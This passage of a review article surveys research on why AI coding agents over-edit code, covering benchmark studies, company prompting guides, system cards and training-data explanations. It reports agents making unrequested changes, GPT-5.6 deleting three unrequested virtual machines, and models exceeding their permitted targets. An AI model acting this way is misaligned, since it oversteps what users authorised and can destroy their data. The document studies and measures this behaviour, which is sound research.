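Gloaguen and colleagues describe the problem as an "action bias", but another of their results does not fit a simple tendency to act. In 150 tasks they replaced the developer's fix with a failed patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet left this broken code alone in 71% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. Both models left correct code alone less often. These tasks were harder, since the two models solved only about a quarter of them even without the failed patch. Still, the models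 seem to have reacted to signs that someone had dealt with the issue and been bad at telling whether the fix worked.

Giving the agents permission to do nothing raised these figures to 81% and 94%. The instruction made them edit less whether or not the code needed an edit, so it had more effect on their willingness to edit than on their judgment about when to edit.

### Over-compliance or a fair reading

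A user who reports a bug that has already been fixed is mistaken, and would presumably want to know. A request to improve code is harder to judge, because code can almost always be changed in some way. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested how long agents keep changing code when asked repeatedly. They used 50 short Java solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. For each one, a simulated user asked for refactoring ten times in a row, without ever naming a target or a reason. Across five models, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

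On the algorithm problems, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit at about the third turn on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about the fifth, while the three GPT models mostly kept editing until the end. Before first stopping, the models had changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. On the student projects, which are much longer, they had changed 0.5 to 0.9 times as many lines as the original contained.

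Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance, meaning that the agent edits to satisfy the user rather than to improve the code. But a user who asks for refactoring wants the code to change, and one who asks again is presumably not satisfied. Measures of complexity and poor design also improved sharply after the first turn, then levelled off, so at least the first edit was a fair reading of the request. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their user is a worst case and "semi-adversarial".

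Jiang and colleagues also tried a simulated expert who gave concrete directions, and the agents changed even more code before stopping. The researchers take this as a sign that over-compliance does not depend on the wording. But the agents could just as well have changed more code because the expert asked for specific changes.

The later turns are better evidence of over-compliance. Opus 4.8 first declined to edit, but when the user kept asking, it made changes totaling 6.7 times the original program's length. In each program, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 functions or classes that it had added earlier. These reversals are hard to explain as consistent judgments about what the code needed.

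A more striking but less reliable figure is that Opus 4.8 edited the code in 72% of the student-project turns in which it indicated that no edit was needed. Jiang and colleagues found these turns by searching the model's reasoning and replies for key phrases, which they had tuned to pick out turns without edits. They counted a phrase in a turn with an edit as a search error in one calculation, but as the model contradicting itself when they calculated the 72%. In some of these cases, the model may have finished an edit and then remarked that the code was now fine.

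Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the programs still worked afterward, so some of the changes may be mistakes rather than over-editing.

Over-compliance can explain why an agent edits code that needs no edit, since doing nothing resembles refusing the request. It explains less about ordinary bug fixes, where the one-line repair already does what the user asked. The other 59 lines must have another cause, such as training that taught the model to treat a more thorough change as a better answer.

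### Code written by another model

The existing code, as well as the request, may affect how much a model rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggested that a model makes mistakes when it has to work within code it would not have written. If so, a model might also rewrite other people's code to match its own habits, and change its own code less.

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested the second part of this. They collected changes to functions in open-source Rust projects and had five models each write their own working version of the function as it was before the change. They discarded versions that were too similar to the developer's. Every model then made the same requested change to every version, including its own. For each task, the researchers scaled the edit sizes so that the smallest of the five edits scored 0 and the largest 1.

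| Model making the edit | Score on its own code | Scores on the other models' code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The four open models made smaller edits to their own code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and 7 of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only closed model, showed no such pattern. Zhong and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 14%, which appears to be the gap between 0.24 and 0.38 in the first row. If so, it is a difference of 0.14 on their scale from 0 to 1 and does not mean that 14% of an edit was unnecessary.

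A model's own code and the other models' code came from partly different tasks, which weakens the comparison. Each model wrote working versions of a different set of functions, from 79 usable tasks for Olmo 3 7B to 603 for Qwen3.5. Scaling within each task reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The study measured how much the models changed, but not whether the result looked more like their own code. One edit does look like habit. When Olmo 3 7B edited a function by Qwen3.5, it renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` for no reason connected with the request. A proper test could check whether editing brings code closer to what the editing model would have written from scratch. The results so far make it plausible that habit contributes to over-editing in some models, but it cannot be the main cause, because Olmo 3 7B made far larger edits than the other models even to its own code.

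Zhong and colleagues also gave Olmo 3 7B a list of ten guidelines for minimal editing, including instructions to leave names, control flow and error handling alone. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of the models and larger on code written by the other two. Zhu and colleagues got a much better result with a single clause. Olmo 3 7B is a small model that passed all the tests on only 12% to 24% of these tasks, so it may have been bad at following a long list while attempting a hard edit.

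When an instruction to make smaller edits fails, that doesn't prove the model cannot make them. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model with a reward for both passing tests and staying close to the original code, its edits shrank by more than half on their scale. Part of this drop came from the model returning about a fifth of the functions unchanged, but its edits were also smaller on the tasks it solved both before and after training.

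### What prompting says about training

For most of the models in these tests, part of the excess is a default that an instruction can change. These models can therefore probably make small edits, but the tests don't show how they acquired the default. Any stage of training could have produced it, and a clear instruction might override it whichever stage did.

Researchers who have suggested a cause disagree. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning, because nearly all of its tasks require a change and an agent that does nothing earns no reward. Jiang and colleagues point to research that blames preference training for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Neither group trained a model to test its explanation.

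Both ideas can be tested. If Gloaguen and colleagues are right, adding reinforcement learning tasks where nothing needs fixing should make a model leave correct code alone more often. Zhan and colleagues' no-edit rate would be a natural measure of this. If preference training is responsible, raters comparing an honest "no change needed" with a harmless but pointless tidy-up should tend to choose the tidy-up.

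## Tracing unneeded code in agents' patches to real repositories

Goel and colleagues look for unneeded code in agents' finished patches by removing one piece at a time and rerunning the tests. If the tests still pass without a piece, they look up the step at which the agent wrote it. They start from the finished patch because nobody knows the smallest fix in a real repository. Prompting experiments show that instructions can change how much a model edits, but they don't show which parts of a patch are unnecessary or when the model wrote them.

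They did this for 7,660 successful solutions from 18 models, all running in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 are for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. The other 932 are for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, most of which involve adding new features.

### How the method works

An agent's log records every edit, but not what the files looked like between edits. Goel and colleagues start from the original files and repeat the agent's edits in order, noting which step last wrote or deleted each line. They discard the run if the result differs from the patch the agent submitted. About 97% of the SWE-bench Verified runs passed this check.

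Next, they split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines in the same file, counting each new file as a single block. They sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and changes to comments or formatting.

Each block is assigned to the latest step that touched any of its lines, and that step is given a role. In a debugging step, the agent explores the code, reproduces the bug or tries out an idea. In a fix step, it writes what it treats as its solution, and in a revision step, it reworks that solution after seeing a test result or reviewing it again. Simple rules label the obvious cases, such as an edit that adds only print statements. GPT-6.1 Sol labels the rest, using the issue, the edit and the agent's comments.

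Finally, they restore one code block at a time to its original state, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task's tests. A block counts as needed if restoring it makes a test fail. Code necessity is the share of blocks that are needed.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bug. The call `parse_date("")` should return `None` but raises an error, and the developer's fix adds two lines. The agent reads the code, reproduces the error with a small script, and makes four edits before deleting the script:

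| Step | What the agent writes | Role of the step | Tests without this block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A check on the type of the input | Debugging | Pass |
| 4 | A line that logs debugging information | Debugging | Pass |
| 5 | The fix for the empty string | Fix | Fail |
| 6 | A new name for a local variable | Revision | Pass |

The tests need one block of the four, so the patch scores 1/4. Two of the three unneeded blocks come from debugging.

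The method can miss unneeded code inside a block. If an agent replaces one faulty line with 60 consecutive lines, they form a single block, and the whole block counts as needed because removing it brings the bug back. Patches with only one code block always score 1, and they make up half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's. A patch can therefore score high even if it contains the kind of rewriting that Zhu and colleagues measured in single functions. The method can also wrongly count two blocks as unneeded when either one is enough to pass the tests, because removing just one changes nothing.

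### Why agents' patches are longer

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the difference comes from tests. SWE-bench keeps the developers' tests in a separate patch, so this ratio counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. Outside test files the ratio is 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers did.

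Goel and colleagues count all unneeded blocks as extra edits. They also count all test edits, because removing a test can't show whether anyone wanted it. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments or formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, where the patches have about six times as many blocks, code made up 58% and tests 26%.

The tests that agents add seem useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. Adding a test also doesn't change the program, so it hardly counts as over-editing, though a user who wanted a short patch might disagree.

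Test edits cannot explain the large patches that Luo and colleagues found in 28 older repair systems. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did, but the median number of solved patches with test or reproduction edits was only 7 per system. Some of the disagreement with Goel and colleagues may come from how the two studies average. Luo and colleagues average the ratios of individual tasks, so a one-line fix that grows to ten lines raises their result substantially. For code, Goel and colleagues divide the total lines agents changed by the total developers changed, so the same patch has little effect. They report that agents and developers changed the same amount of code in the median task, but a minority of very long patches for small bugs could still produce a high average like the one Luo and colleagues report.

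### Whether agents leave more unneeded code than developers

On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches had an average code necessity of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for developers' patches to the same issues. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly above the developers, four scored about the same, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored below them. On DeepSWE, agents and developers were nearly equal, at 0.797 and 0.785.

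By these averages, about 11% of an agent's code blocks are unneeded, but single-block patches lower that figure. Pooled across all patches, about 26% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, and 33% of the developers'. Developers presumably had a reason for most of their unneeded blocks, so "unneeded" often means only that the tests don't check what the code does.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, showed how much such tests can miss. They had a language model write new tests that would pass on the agent's patch or the developer's, but not both. Of the passing patches from three repair systems, 29.6% behaved differently from the developer's. The researchers inspected 77 of these. In 27% of them, the difference arose because the agent changed behaviour that the developer left alone, and in 5% because the agent left out a change that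 the developer made. Most of the added changes handled special cases or added safety checks, but some did harm. One patch fixed its bug but also repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate items in a list.

Goel and colleagues adapted this idea to single blocks. Without seeing the developer's patch, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scripts that call the changed code and print the results. The researchers then ran the scripts with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could check, 89% changed behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. The rest were checks that had no effect or repeated an existing check. Most of the unneeded code was therefore more than cosmetic, and a reviewer would have to read it.

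Running the same scripts on the developer's version allowed a stricter check. If removing a block changes behaviour, and the developer's version behaves like the patch with the block in place, the block counts as needed even though no test covers it. This reverses the comparison with developers:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
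| makes the task's tests fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes the tests fail or undoes behaviour that the developer's version shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes the tests fail or changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The check in the middle row favours developers by design. A developer's block that changes behaviour automatically matches the developer's own patch, so the check reclassified 84% of developers' unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of agents'. If an agent sensibly handled an input the developer had overlooked, its code would still count as unneeded. The measure in the bottom row has the opposite fault, since it counts every change in behaviour as needed, including changes nobody wanted.

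None of the three rows settles whether agents over-edit more than developers, but the scripts give firmer evidence that agents do over-edit. For 1,586 of the agents' blocks, or 45% of those checked, the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed. In these blocks, roughly one for every four patches, the agent changed something that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required. Some of these changes may be improvements, but the issue apparently didn't require them.

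Agents may have done well partly because the models had memorized solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its tasks or solutions may have been in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the developer's patch will tend to write similar code. DeepSWE should reduce this problem because it uses original tasks, and agents only matched developers on it.

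A better test would ask programmers which blocks they would remove. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for such a study but have no human labels yet. Instead, they checked whether unneeded blocks tend to lie outside the functions that the developer had changed. Unneeded blocks were more likely to be outside those functions, though only 43% of them were. A block's size predicted whether it was outside them no better than chance.

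For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches from five models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected patches that developers had really merged (32%). One reason they could give was poor code quality, which covered verbose code, bad style and ignored project standards. METR doesn't separate these, so the study doesn't show how often over-editing was the problem.

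### Debugging leftovers

Debugging leftovers appear to account for little of the over-editing. Goel and colleagues found that fix steps wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks and revision steps wrote 11%. Debugging steps, in which the agent was exploring or trying things out, wrote only 154 blocks (about 4%), in just 55 patches. On DeepSWE, the debugging share was also about 4%.

Of the code blocks that survived from debugging steps, in which the agent tried out an idea, 40% were unneeded, compared with 25% of those from fix steps. But agents kept very little code from debugging steps, so it could account for only a little of the unneeded code.

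Real patches therefore rarely resemble the `parse_date` example, in which the agent wrote two of the three unneeded blocks while debugging. Goel and colleagues say that unneeded code usually looks like the renamed variable. This comparison is right about when agents write unneeded code but misleading about what the code does, because renaming a local variable does not change behaviour and 89% of the unneeded blocks changed it.

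Before the main experiments, the researchers registered the hypothesis that debugging leftovers make up much of the unneeded material. They would count a share of at least 40% as support, and would look for causes in training if the share was below 15%. Over all blocks, including tests, the share was 26%, between the two thresholds. Nearly all of that was tests that agents had written before the fix, so the researchers switched to non-test code, where the share was 3.9%. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on this switch. The switch seems justified because they cannot determine with their method whether a test is needed.

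The step labels are another possible weakness, because a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, assigned them and no person checked them. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 10,000 steps, the two models agreed 89% of the time on whether a step was debugging. This is only moderate agreement, because many steps are easy to classify. In the most common disagreement, Opus 5.5 chose "fix" where GPT-6.1 Sol had chosen a debugging role. Using Opus 5.5's labels for those steps would make the debugging share even smaller.

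The rule for assigning blocks could also undercount leftovers. If an agent adds a check while debugging and later adjusts it while writing the fix, the check counts as part of the fix, though by then the agent has arguably adopted it as part of the solution. Even if every revision step counted as debugging, the share would rise only to about 15%.

Agents also seem to write much of the unneeded code on purpose. In patches with both unneeded code and test edits, 38% of the test blocks refer to names that appear only in the unneeded code. An agent would have little reason to write tests for code it had forgotten to delete.

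In a self-review experiment, Goel and colleagues showed each patch to the model that had written it, or to a close relative, and asked it to justify every change and drop the rest. The models dropped 41% of the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests and that changed behaviour in a way the developer's version did not. They dropped only 3% of the blocks that were needed to pass the tests. The models could therefore recognise some of the unrequested changes they had submitted, once they were asked to justify them. They kept the other 59%, perhaps because they considered extra checks and special cases part of a good fix.

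This is strong evidence against leftovers as a main cause in successful patches from recent models. It points towards training, because the model writes the unneeded code as part of its solution, but it does not test any kind of training. An unclear issue or a general preference for thorough fixes would also lead the model to write extra code in the fix steps. Goel and colleagues planned to test whether a preservation instruction reduces unneeded code from fix steps, but did not run the experiment.

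### Older agents and the design of the system

Leftovers were a larger problem in older agents. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, followed five repair systems through SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They compared patch sizes on the more than 400 tasks for which every system using a given model had produced a patch. The table gives the average number of changed lines:

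| Author of the patch | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentless | 22 | 23 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23 | not tested |
| MASAI | not tested | 29 |
| SWE-Agent | 102 | 246 |
| OpenHands | 474 | 331 |
| Developers, same tasks | 39 | 38 |

Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI take the model through a fixed series of stages, such as finding the fault, writing a patch and checking it. SWE-Agent and OpenHands let the model choose its own commands and create files. OpenHands produced patches more than 20 times as long as those from Agentless when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more than 14 times as long when both used GPT-4o.

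Much of the extra length was in new files. SWE-Agent and OpenHands added between 1.6 and 4 files per patch on average, while the fixed systems added none. Some were leftover scripts the agent had written to reproduce the bug, about one per patch for OpenHands with GPT-4o. METR also had to remove stray debugging files by hand before maintainers reviewed patches from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

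The line counts include failed patches, and a short patch may be incomplete. On hard tasks, Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 33 lines on average, while developers changed 116. Even among successful patches with that model, the median difference from the developer's patch was 345 characters for Agentless and 1,528 for OpenHands. One agent wrote 53 lines of fallback logic and checks for an issue that the developer had fixed in seven. Ceka and colleagues did not remove parts of the patches and rerun the tests, so their figures don't show how much of the code was unneeded.

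Goel and colleagues found that switching between current general-purpose agents had almost no effect on code necessity. They ran some of their models in other agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and compared the patches on tasks that both agents had solved. Average code necessity changed by at most 0.02. All of these agents let the model choose its own steps, so the result may not apply to systems with fixed steps, like Agentless. The design of older agents evidently did have a large effect on how many files they left behind.

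The same data suggest that repeated refinement, one of the design choices that Luo and colleagues blame for large patches, is not the main source of unneeded code. About 29% of the code from revision steps was unneeded, only slightly more than for code from the first fix. Goel and colleagues also examined 3,031 solved patches that agents had continued to edit after their own tests first passed. Most of the unneeded code was already present at that point, so stopping there would have raised average code necessity only from 0.700 to 0.710.

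### Whether more successful models write more unneeded code

On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found no relation between the share of tasks a model solved and its code necessity. The rank correlation was −0.10, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed. A strong negative correlation might have been expected if training for success teaches models to over-edit. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

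On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59 across 17 models, so models that solved more tasks tended to write more unneeded code. This may be because better models solve harder tasks, which may call for more code that the tests don't cover. But the correlation was still −0.52 when the researchers compared each model with the average of all models on the same tasks.

Rewarding models only for passing tests could produce this pattern. A request for a new feature rarely lists every case the tests will check, so a model that handles extra cases will sometimes pass where a narrower solution fails. Training would reinforce the habit, even on tasks where the extra code achieves nothing. SWE-bench Verified might not show the effect because its fixes are short and often consist of a single block.

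The correlation is weak evidence for that account, because models that solve more tasks differ in many other ways. They may notice more edge cases, or the companies that made them may have trained them on the choices of raters who like thorough work. Many of the 17 models also come from the same few companies, so they are not independent examples. The label "unneeded" is also imprecise on DeepSWE, where the developers' own patches scored only 0.785 and the stricter check was not available.

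Comparing releases within a model family removes some of these differences. The last column shows how far each model's code necessity on DeepSWE was above or below the average for the same tasks:

| Releases, by version number | DeepSWE tasks solved | Code necessity relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 50%, 65%, 67% | +0.045, +0.027, −0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 5.5 | 42%, 57% | +0.017, +0.042 |
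| Gemini Flash 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 42%, 68%, 66% | +0.001, −0.047, −0.049 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 Sol, 6.1 Sol | 58%, 60%, 68% | −0.018, −0.020, −0.021 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 Luna | 21%, 47% | +0.023, +0.011 |

Opus and Gemini Flash wrote more unneeded code as they improved, while the two GPT families changed little. Sonnet 5.5 solved many more tasks than Sonnet 5 and, if anything, wrote less unneeded code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, solved 66% of the tasks with a code necessity 0.032 above average. Models can therefore become good at long tasks without writing more unneeded code. If success-driven training encourages unneeded code, the effect must depend on how each company trains its models.

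## What model developers and programmers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models do more than users ask, and OpenAI has published some comparisons between releases. But no company appears to have said what in its training makes its models over-edit. Outsiders don't know how the companies trained each release, so they can only guess from how the models behave. Programmers have offered guesses, usually without evidence.

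### OpenAI's figure for GPT-4.1

The most direct company figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025), which reported that extraneous code edits fell from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-4.1 in internal tests. OpenAI did not define an extraneous edit, and the percentages could be shares of edits, answers or tasks.

OpenAI's 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the repair tests of Zhu and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 had an average excess edit distance of 0.31, one of the higher values. OpenAI may have counted only obvious intrusions, such as changes to an unrelated function, which can't occur in the repair tests because each input is a single short function. The figure is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 improved on OpenAI's own measure, but not that its edits were small. OpenAI's later prompting guides contain no comparable figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the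 improvement lasted.

OpenAI gave no reason for the drop, but it said it had specifically trained GPT-4.1 to follow diff formats more reliably. On a set of exercises from the coding tool Aider, the share solved in a diff format rose from 18% with GPT-4o to 53% with GPT-4.1. Training on diffs might teach a model to leave other code alone, since it has to specify each passage it changes.

However, the share of tasks solved by writing out whole files also rose, from 31% to 52%. On the hard part of OpenAI's own instruction-following test, GPT-4.1 scored 49% and GPT-4o 29%. Because several things improved at once, any of them could have caused the drop in extraneous edits.

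OpenAI also cited Windsurf, a coding tool whose users found GPT-4.1 about 50% less likely to repeat unnecessary edits or to read code in overly narrow steps. This figure covers both editing and reading, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

### Warnings in prompting guides

AI companies' prompting guides are fairly candid about their models' faults, because customers can work around a fault only if they know about it. In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to "overengineer": they may create files the task doesn't need, introduce needless abstractions or make the code more flexible than the user asked for. Anthropic suggests telling the model that a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up, and that it shouldn't add error handling for situations that can't happen. Zhu and colleagues found similar defensive code in most large rewrites.

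Anthropic has acknowledged similar behavior in later models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes an instruction to prevent "unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort", where effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a request. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps nobody requested or apply its own judgment about what the task should be.

The remark about effort describes when Fable 5 is likely to over-edit, but not how this tendency arose. Anthropic published no measurements with the remark, and Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning made no consistent difference to over-editing in the models they tested.

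OpenAI's warnings are narrower. Its coding tips for GPT-5 described the model as thorough by default, but this referred to gathering context, not editing. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that GPT-5.2 may write more code than a minimal interface design calls for, and suggests telling the model to implement "EXACTLY and ONLY" what the user requests. *Using GPT-5.6* describes that model as potentially "proactive and persistent" and recommends requiring confirmation before it materially expands a task.

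OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* praises GPT-6 Astra for respecting task boundaries and admits only that the model may test small changes more broadly than they require. *Using GPT-6.2* does not directly say that the model makes extra edits, but it presents its sample prompts as responses to behaviour OpenAI has seen. One of these prompts tells the model to skip most new tests and avoid unnecessary abstraction.

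These warnings don't reliably show which models over-edit most. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the models Anthropic criticises, but it made the smallest edits when Zhu and colleagues asked models to preserve the code. GPT-5.5 over-edited heavily under the plain request, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* contains no warning about unneeded code changes.

Both companies also describe models that do too little. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to carry on, and offers a prompt telling it to "bias towards action". Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes only suggests changes when the user may have wanted it to make them.

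Anthropic also advises programmers to tone down instructions they wrote to make older models more thorough, because the Claude 4.6 models are more proactive and may overreact to them. Some over-editing in everyday use may therefore come from old instructions. Such instructions can't explain the results of Zhu and colleagues, who gave the models a short request that included none.

Anthropic also removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. If those evaluations check only whether the code works, they would not detect larger edits.

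The complaints about doing too little suggest another possible cause. Training a model to finish long tasks without stopping might also make it do more on small ones. This would fit Goel and colleagues' finding that, on long tasks, more successful models tended to write more unneeded code. But neither company gives this explanation in its guides, and some models in that study succeeded without the extra code.

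### System cards and doing more than the user asked

System cards are reports that companies publish on a model's safety and behaviour when they release it. OpenAI's cards cover whether a model takes actions that the user did not authorise, which is a broader problem than over-editing. Renaming a variable without being asked is at most a mild case.

OpenAI had GPT-5.5 redo steps from past internal coding sessions and compared its behaviour with that of GPT-5.4. According to the blogger eido-askayo (2026), the company found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all of the difference was of low severity. The increase came partly from GPT-5.5 acting as though existing work was its own. In the bug-repair tests of Zhu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.5 made slightly smaller edits than GPT-5.4.

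OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, though it still does so rarely. OpenAI attributes this to "overeagerness to complete the task and interpreting user instructions too permissively", as quoted by the software vendor Hyrax (2026). In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it deleted three others.

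This is the closest OpenAI comes to naming a cause, but it describes the model's behaviour, not the training that produced it. It also doesn't fully explain over-editing, at least for GPT-5.5, which still did about half as much excess editing when asked to preserve the code.

OpenAI does disclose a change in training for a related test, which checks whether a model can complete a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. For earlier models, the company relied on extra cautionary prompts. It trained GPT-5.6 to preserve the user's changes and data without those prompts, while also making the model more autonomous.

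GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. The combined score matters because a model can avoid overwrites by changing nothing. The small drop in avoidance could be a side effect of greater autonomy. But if OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with the cautionary prompts, removing those prompts could also explain the drop.

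OpenAI reported a much larger change for the next generation, GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement of the model describes a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The test is also weak evidence about edit size, since a model can stay within the one file it has permission to change and still rewrite all of it.

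In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties, yet its prompting guide warns that the same model can expand a task. Both statements can be true if Anthropic regards unrequested steps as a nuisance for users rather than a safety problem. A safety assessment that reports no new concerns is therefore not evidence that a model makes small edits.

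OpenAI's unfavourable results are more credible than its GPT-4.1 figure because the company had little to gain by publishing them. But they come from finished models, so they can't show which stage of training caused the behaviour.

### Programmers' guesses about the cause

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who left the company in 2024, has guessed that reinforcement learning leads language models to write code that guards against extremely unlikely errors. In a post on X in October 2025, he complained about such code, joked that the training had left models terrified of exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program, and called for better rewards. He also wrote that he didn't know what the labs were doing during this training, and he offered no experiment to support his guess.

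The guess is plausible. If an unhandled exception makes a program fail its tests, a reward based only on tests favours code that catches exceptions, and a model might learn to add such code everywhere. Zhu and colleagues found a large amount of defensive code, which fits this explanation. But it would fit equally well if the cause were raters preferring code that looks careful.

Exception handling is also only part of over-editing. Chai and colleagues found that models often rename variables or reorder statements, which doesn't prevent crashes. These changes need another explanation even if Karpathy is right about exceptions.

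Karpathy knows far more than most programmers about how companies train models, but he left OpenAI well before it released its 2025 models, so his remark is best treated as an informed hypothesis. A developer could test it by counting the exception handlers a model adds to the same programs at several points during reinforcement learning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, criticised that model's "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" but did not explain the behaviour. He relied on OpenAI's system card and did not yet have access to the model, so his criticism is not independent evidence.

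Programmers who use the models tend to notice and post about striking failures, such as a 60-line rewrite to fix a one-character bug, and have little reason to post about a one-line fix. Their reports therefore show that over-editing annoys people, but not how often it happens. They are even weaker evidence of its cause, because users see only the finished code, and an unnecessary input check looks the same whether the model learned it from example programs, raters or tests.

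## Training data: whole files, edits and fine-tuning experiments

The training-data explanation combines three claims: code models learn mostly from complete programs, this makes them regenerate code when they should edit it, and this habit is why the models people use over-edit. The first claim doesn't establish the other two, because a model trained mostly on finished files may also have learned to copy, and companies train models further before release.

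### How much of the data consists of edits

Complete programs probably make up most of the code that a model learns from, although the leading companies do not publish the proportions. Public instruction examples also tend to contain complete code rather than edits. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* reports that two well-known sources of synthetic coding examples, CodeAlpaca and Evol-Instruct, concentrate on single functions and cover few editing tasks. InstructCoder consists of edits, but only to short Python functions.

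Some models do train on edits, though. The pretraining data for StarCoder and StarCoder2 included some, and two other open models, OctoCoder and EditCoder, were fine-tuned on edits in the form of commits. Most of the new code in a commit usually repeats the old. *Cascaded Code Editing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software updates change only 15% of the source code on average. A model that learns to predict the new version from the old one therefore trains on many examples of code being left unchanged.

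The proportion of whole files to edits in the training data may not matter much. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* trains the Qwen2.5 coding models on 229 million more tokens of artificial editing examples, which changed how well they edit. The models had already learned from up to 5.5 trillion tokens, about 24,000 times as many. Late training affects a model far more than its share of the data would suggest, so even if a corpus were almost entirely finished files, we could infer little from that about how the final model edits.

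Commits are also imperfect training data for small edits. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* reports that fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on CommitPackFT, a filtered collection of GitHub commits, lowered its score on HumanEvalFix, a set of small bug repairs, from 71% to 60%, and its score on the Aider exercises from 44% to 21%. The paper attributes the drops to the data's limited quality and variety, and to commit messages that barely describe the change. A large commit with a vague message might teach a model that a short request justifies a large edit. Goel and colleagues found that about a third of the code blocks in developers' own patches were not needed to pass the tests, so real changes often go beyond the smallest fix.

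Artificial edits could pass over-editing from the model that writes them to the model trained on them, though nobody seems to have checked. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to write a flawed program, then an improved version, then a request that fits the difference. A model then scored each example on whether the edit was correct, whether it followed the request, the quality of the code and of the request, and how useful the example would be for training. None of these scores directly measures the size of the edit. If the model that writes the examples over-edits, its examples probably do too. Zhu and colleagues measured an excess edit distance of 0.21 in Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to Llama 3.3 70B.

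### Fine-tuning on smallest fixes

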